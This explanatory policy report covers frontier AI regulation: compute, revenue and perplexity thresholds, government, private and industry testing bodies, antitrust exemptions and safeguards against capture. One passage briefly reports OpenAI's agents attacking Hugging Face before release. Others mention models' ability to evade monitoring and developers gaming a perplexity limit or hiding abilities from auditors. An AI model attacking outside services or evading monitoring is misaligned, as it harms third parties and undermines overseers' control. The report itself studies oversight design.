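Revenue is easy to verify because auditors already check it, but a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Research spending would be a better trigger for a company like that, but it is easier to manipulate because accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI research.

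Neither trigger would cover a small laboratory with a dangerous model. A specialised biology model could fall into this gap. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2 percent of California's threshold. Its developers chose to leave viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. None of the threshold-based rules now in force required that precaution, and another laboratory might not take it.

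Supporters of company-based rules can reply that a company spending billions will almost always be the first to build a general-purpose model with a new dangerous ability, and that defenders then have a few months before smaller developers catch up. This argument is weaker for models like Evo 2, whose abilities come from unusual data. A separate, lower computing threshold may suit those models better. The revoked executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded.

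### A two-stage design for three developers

Legislators can combine these measures. They can use computing power or spending, which are easy to measure, to decide which developers must test their models, and then use the test results to decide what else those developers must do. Suppose a law requires a developer to test its models if it uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP for any single model or spends more than $500 million a year on AI. The tests cost $2 million a year. Developers whose models show a dangerous ability must also meet a full set of safety duties, which costs another $50 million.

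| | Atlas | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $10 billion | $800 million | $30 million |
| Computation used for its newest model | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP, to retrain an open-weight model |
| What the model can do | Break into well-defended networks | Translate documents and answer customers | Give expert help with pathogens |
| Must the developer test? | Yes | Yes | No |
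| Duties after testing | Full safety duties | Publish results, test again after major changes | None |
| Yearly cost | $52 million (0.5% of spending) | $2 million (0.25%) | Nothing |

The design gives sensible results for both Atlas and Birch. If crossing the compute line triggered every duty at once, Birch would pay $52 million, or 6.5 percent of its spending, to control dangers its model does not pose.

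A law that required every company to test would find Cedar's model, but each company of Cedar's size would pay $2 million, nearly 7 percent of its spending. If there were 500 such companies and only one had a dangerous model, they would spend $1 billion to find it. That might still be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but a short screening test at $20,000 per company would cost $10 million in total, and only companies with worrying results would need the full set of tests. The short test would miss some dangerous models, especially if developers did not try hard to bring out their abilities.

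Officials could also have the power to designate models such as Cedar's, as the European Commission does. They would first have to learn about Cedar's model, perhaps from an employee or from researchers who had downloaded the weights. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and allowing appeals would make it harder to misuse that power for political reasons.

The second stage also depends on reliable tests. If the tests missed a dangerous ability in Birch's model, the law would mistakenly release Birch from most of its duties. Legislators who distrust the tests can keep some duties, such as protecting the model's weights, for every developer that reaches the second stage, whatever its test results.

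### Moving the line, getting around it and paying more at it

A fixed compute threshold covers more harmless models as computation gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. But as algorithms improve, a growing number of dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator that looked only at its growing workload would raise the threshold and exempt even more dangerous models. Anthropic's proposal avoids this conflict by lowering the compute threshold only for large developers, so small companies with routine models stay exempt.

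In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators without a new act of parliament. This power keeps the law current, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby officials outside public view. One safeguard would be to require officials to review the threshold every year and publish the evidence for keeping or changing it.

Some developers will try to stay under the threshold, as French employers apparently did with their reported headcounts. A developer could train a model in several steps and count each one separately, or move its AI work to a subsidiary with little revenue. Drafters can close those gaps by writing rules that count all of a model's training together and include the revenue of affiliated companies. Distillation is harder to detect because an outsider examining a finished model may not be able to tell whose outputs it learned from.

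If compliance costs start abruptly at a computing threshold, developers have a reason to stay just below it, and a low threshold makes those costs larger relative to the cost of training. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and the chips and energy cost about $40 million. At that price, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $20 million and one of 10²⁶ costs $200 million. If compliance costs $15 million a year, as in the earlier rough calculation, it adds 75 percent to the cost of the smaller run but only 7.5 percent to the larger one. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ could save $15 million a year by training for slightly less time, and its model would be barely worse. Computation has become cheaper since GPT-4, so these percentages would now be higher.

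Legislators can make the jump in duties smaller by spreading them over several thresholds, so that a developer publishes basic information at one and hires outside evaluators only at a higher one. They can also give a company a year or two to comply after it first crosses a threshold. A revenue condition also helps, because a company that earns more than $500 million a year is unlikely to weaken its best model to save $15 million.

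### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure, which would set a limit on the models themselves instead of determining which developers have duties. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one-half, its log-perplexity is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

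The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that a developer can't escape it by training more efficiently, because perplexity measures what pre-training achieved. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

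Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on November 30. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. For now the proposal is for another voluntary commitment, though a legislature could adopt the same measure.

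OpenAI published scores on a sample of its own code for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these scores that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A compute threshold might not have detected this change if much of it came from better methods.

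Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in the same data, although they came nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pre-training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress, which is a serious gap.

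### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to the proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed it, published Anthropic's scores and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Perplexity does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, lists the figures that Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training score, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training score than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

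Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the perplexity score got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign every Z a probability of zero, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

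Finally, Kaplan objects that the limit could make models less safe. If companies could not improve pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

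Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If so, a perplexity limit could cut the pace of progress by about half at most, and probably by less, because companies would move researchers and chips to the unrestricted kind of training. Even half would be a substantial slowdown, so Kaplan's first objection shows that the measure is incomplete, but not that it is useless.

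Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, two models that predict a passage equally well might both have a total score of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their averages are 0.92 and 0.67. A rule that stops models averaging below 0.7 would stop only the second. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same text for every company. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce a shared text fairly easily.

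Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods even if they could not use them on their largest models. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. A thief or a departing employee could also take the unused methods to a competitor. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would provide more time, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on pre-training methods.

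Kaplan would keep perplexity but have developers also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of the work of building new models, and people's ability to monitor those models, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to control, but they share the difficulties of capability tests. Perplexity needs less judgement, but Larsen and colleagues expect that a perplexity limit would still need skilled auditors who could read a company's training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

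## Who should set the tests and check compliance

Whatever threshold legislators choose, somebody has to write the tests, run them and decide what counts as a pass. California leaves nearly all of this to the developer. The work could instead go to a government agency, government-licensed private assessors, or a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under government supervision).

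| | Government agency | Licensed private assessors | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Knows government secrets about weapons and attackers, but can't match industry pay | Can pay market salaries, though few qualified groups exist | Can borrow its members' own engineers |
| **Speed** | Slow to hire and to change rules | Fast if there are enough assessors | Can change minor rules immediately |
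| **Independence** | Doesn't need developers' money, but politicians can interfere | Weak if developers choose and pay the assessor | Weak unless outsiders control the board and a regulator supervises it |
| **Openness to newcomers** | Can test small developers for free | Fees cost small developers relatively more | Large members may write rules that suit themselves |

Many proposals mix these arrangements, for instance by having an agency write the standard and private companies run the tests.

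### CAISI and its deadline

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its advantage over a private tester is the government's classified intelligence. An official with a security clearance could compare a model's advice on pathogens with what the government knows about real weapons. Khan thinks this is a reason for the government to do the testing itself, but notes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form.

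OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so models could go untested whenever CAISI had too few staff. Suppose developers submit 15 models a year, each evaluation takes one team a month, and CAISI has two teams. CAISI can evaluate 24 models a year, but if four arrive in the same month, two will be released without an evaluation. A developer with a model of doubtful safety would have a reason to submit it in a busy month. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. In this example, the extension would delay the last two models by a month so that they could be tested.

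Khan reads a draft House bill from June as implying a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Computing power would be a fairly small expense, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. Hiring is the harder problem, because most federal civil servants can earn no more than about $200,000 a year, far less than leading developers pay experienced researchers. CAISI would still have to recruit from those developers, since almost nobody else has the expertise. Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules for people who move between the two.

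The agency could also depend on industry for its methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with developers, partly from data they supply. Khan warns that even a neutral law would then amount to an industry regime, because whoever designs the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Khan would still let developers contribute, since their knowledge is hard to do without, but would have CAISI publish its methods, get them independently validated and keep the final say.

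Political interference is a separate danger. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump already in effect licenses the release of powerful models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The June executive order described its reviews as voluntary, so this claim is about how officials act in practice. A statute could require an agency to publish its standards and explain its decisions, which would make favouritism easier to challenge.

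### Assessors that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* proposes that the government set the outcome it wants and license private companies to check for it. The companies would compete, so one that invented a faster test for cyberattack skills would win business, and officials would not have to develop the test themselves.

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) doubts that this would save officials much work, because they would need their own tests to check whether the assessors' results were valid. Khan asks why the government needs private assessors at all. The government uses them to check the security of cloud services, where there are too many products for officials to examine. There are about five frontier developers, so officials could assess the models themselves and bring in private assessors if the number of models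 grew.

Competition also rewards leniency if developers choose and pay their assessors, as it did among credit-rating agencies before 2008. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements.

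Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit on airborne particles, when 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so they could not say which change mattered most. AI assessors would also be harder to check than factory auditors, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But assigning assessors at random and paying them from a central fund would still remove a developer's power to reward lenient ones.

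California has considered two bills on private assessors. SB 813, as it stood in April 2026, would have set up a state commission to license "independent verification organizations". Developers could choose whether to use one, and those that passed would get some protection in lawsuits. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race to cut corners, since a careless developer can stay out. The legal protection could also give developers more reason to choose a lenient assessor, because its approval would weaken a victim's case in court.

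AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The Assembly passed it in 2025, but it did not become law that year. SB 813 was still pending when Thomas wrote in April. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies whether California should require independent verification.

The House draft from June would make verification mandatory for the most powerful models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares the verification to a crash test. CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from national security agencies and outside experts. Licensed verifiers would monitor the models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

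### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration has long let employees of aircraft makers certify parts of a design on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

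The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Engineers first limited MCAS to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still showed the lower figure. FAA officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how much its role had grown.

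A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

The FAA had delegated for decades while airline travel became much safer, so delegation was not the only cause. But the FAA had handed over so much of the review that its own engineers did not understand a critical system, and they missed a change that Boeing made after the first assessment. AI developers also revise their products late, and might give a model new tools or more autonomy a month after an assessor approves it. A law that relies on private assessors would therefore have to define which changes require a new test, and the supervising agency would need enough experts to question the results.

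In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and created penalties for companies that interfere with them. An outside AI assessor would start out more independent than a Boeing employee was, but it could still lose a customer by reporting unfavorable results.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body in July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote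 that industry should probably provide most of the money because the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

The White House reviewed a similar plan, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The companies went ahead anyway. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three wanted to launch a body, free of government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

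*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), says the working group was still discussing whether the body would test models itself. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive.

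They had not announced what enforcement powers the authority would have or which developers would have to follow its rules. Without a law, it could bind only companies that chose to join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### What FINRA has that the new body may lack

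The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers and keep records, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It has more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion.

But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA, and most of its directors must come from outside the industry. Major rule changes need the SEC's approval after public comment. Minor ones take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

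FINRA's predecessor shows why self-regulatory bodies need supervision. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many popular shares they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and customers paid the difference. The dealers' self-regulatory body did not stop the practice. Two academics noticed it in 1994, and the SEC then forced the body to give outsiders more seats on its board.

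Thomas wants Congress to create a similar body for AI, supervised by an agency. Developers above thresholds for computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join. The body's engineers would know the technology, its fees would pay for market salaries, and it could update a test without waiting for Congress. For example, if a model scored above a limit on a biology test, its developer would have to complete further tests, and the body could suspend the model if the developer released it without completing them. The supervising agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

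Compulsory membership would solve the prisoner's dilemma between rival developers, which a voluntary authority cannot do. Thomas acknowledges that an AI body might have only a dozen powerful members, and wants strong independent directors and whistleblower protections to balance their power.

Thomas is less worried about entrenchment because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that. This is a fair point about costs, but rules can exclude rivals in other ways. For example, a duty to monitor all use would shut out rivals that publish their weights.

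### Why joint standards raise antitrust questions

American courts are wary of agreements between competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a better way to test models with little harm to their customers, but if they agreed not to release any new models before spring, customers would lose several months of competition. Courts treat some agreements to restrict output as illegal without considering their benefits, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a joint delay could be treated this way.

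Even when courts weigh benefits and harms, safety is often a weak defence. In the 1970s a national society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the society was claiming, in effect, that competition itself was harmful.

Companies have also used private safety standards against their rivals. In 1980 a fire-safety association was preparing to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Manufacturers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust claims. A 2004 law lets standards bodies limit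 the antitrust damages they pay, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and include appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part in setting the standards.

Legal uncertainty can discourage useful cooperation too. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation by foreign companies. Official opinions on whether a plan is legal often take months. The Just Security article favours new legislation and recommends a bill whose sponsors received advice from the authors' institute. Still, the consumer lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI shows that the legal risk is real.

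### What the Banks and Schiff bill would exempt

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which U.S. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information or help one another deal with serious risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and theft by hostile countries. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice.

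A company claiming the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. That would be hard for companies whose safety measures often also help them commercially. The Attorney General could also stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), says that price-fixing, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. But the bill explicitly bans these practices only for sharing information and assistance. For agreements to delay or limit AI, the main protection against them is the requirement that safety be the exclusive purpose.

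Suppose three developers agree that only "trusted partners" will get early access to models that can find software flaws, and exclude a small security company that competes with them. The company could sue, and the developers would have to justify their agreement. But the notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so the company might never learn of the agreement. Publishing a summary of each notice would address this. Extending the ban on boycotts to joint delays would close the other gap.

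Critics object to the idea of an exemption as well as its details. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse", and Cohere's Aidan Gomez has accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) makes the milder objection that courts can already tell narrow safety cooperation from collusion. The bill's supporters include Google, which could use the exemption, and Encode AI, an advocacy group that backed California's vetoed SB 1047. Encode's support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as a project of large companies.

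The exemption would leave the legal position of the planned Standards Authority unsettled. An agreement to hold back models until they passed its tests might qualify, but the bill's wording less clearly covers certifying auditors or charging fees. FINRA avoids this problem because Congress authorised the system and the SEC supervises it. Senators also sought to add a narrow AI exemption to the annual defence bill in 2026 (Ashley Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

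### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While Congress debated these systems, two developers voluntarily gave outside assessors access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

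A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors inside a company can see how it uses models before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They can also notice changes the company makes after a formal test. This gives them much better access than a brief evaluation of a finished model would.

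The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. An examiner's agency can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep the assessors, or requires other developers to admit any. A federal deadline of December 31 for hiring outside auditors may make the practice more common, but the auditors' independence will depend on who selects them and what they may publish.

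### SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER

The three main bills in Congress would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Who can block a model** | The Commerce Secretary | The federal regulator, which must approve each model before release | The federal government, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
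| **When a developer must act** | Before using a model internally or releasing it | Before release | By the day of deployment for its public report, in the July version |

None of the bills gives the main role to an industry body. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pure government testing, and it would require the most public staff. Placing ten evaluators in each of five companies would take only 50 people, but they would need rare skills. Most of the bill's duties would not begin for 18 months, which would give the government time to recruit them. However, officials might have to use the bill's emergency powers before the regular evaluators were in place.

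Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated research. But limiting how fast each company's capabilities grow can also preserve the leader's advantage, so officials would have to consider competition when using this power.

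The SAFE outline also proposes civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text when they published the outline in November.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had the Commerce Department license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its disclosure and reporting rules, which would have settled how to count violations, a question California's law leaves open. Trahan has since revised the bill.

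### Safeguards against capture

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes funding the standards from neutral sources, so that developers don't pay the people who define "safe." Industry would fund only shared testing equipment. Industry money is harder to avoid for the testing itself, but if a compulsory levy went into a common fund and the regulator assigned the assessors, a developer could not punish a strict assessor by refusing to pay. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $65 million a year from Anthropic at its recent rate of sales, and $600,000 from a developer with revenue of $600 million.

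Rotation can stop an assessor from becoming too close to a company. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to change at least every five years. AI has so few qualified assessors that METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so regulators may have to rotate individual staff instead of whole organisations. Rotating people too often also has a drawback, since newcomers take time to learn how a developer's systems work.

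Published findings let outsiders see whether one assessor is much more lenient than the others. Some details would help attackers, and developers will want to protect trade secrets. Khan proposes that a regulator hold the full report and that somebody other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. The same rule could cover requests to delay publication, with a fixed limit on any delay.

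Developers also need a way to appeal if a regulator blocks a model or an industry body suspends one. FINRA's decisions can be appealed to a government agency and then to a court, which is a workable example, but a long appeal could ruin a start-up with only one product, so short deadlines would help. Competitors and excluded auditors should also be able to challenge a standard, because the companies that wrote it have no reason to.

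Small developers could have seats on the body that writes the tests. They would know when complying with a rule would require a large legal department or control over every copy of a model. But three large companies could still outvote one small member, and small developers might favour weak tests for their own commercial reasons. A majority of independent directors would address both problems if someone outside the industry chose them. Their ties to companies can change after appointment, so the regulator would need to check for conflicts of interest throughout their terms.
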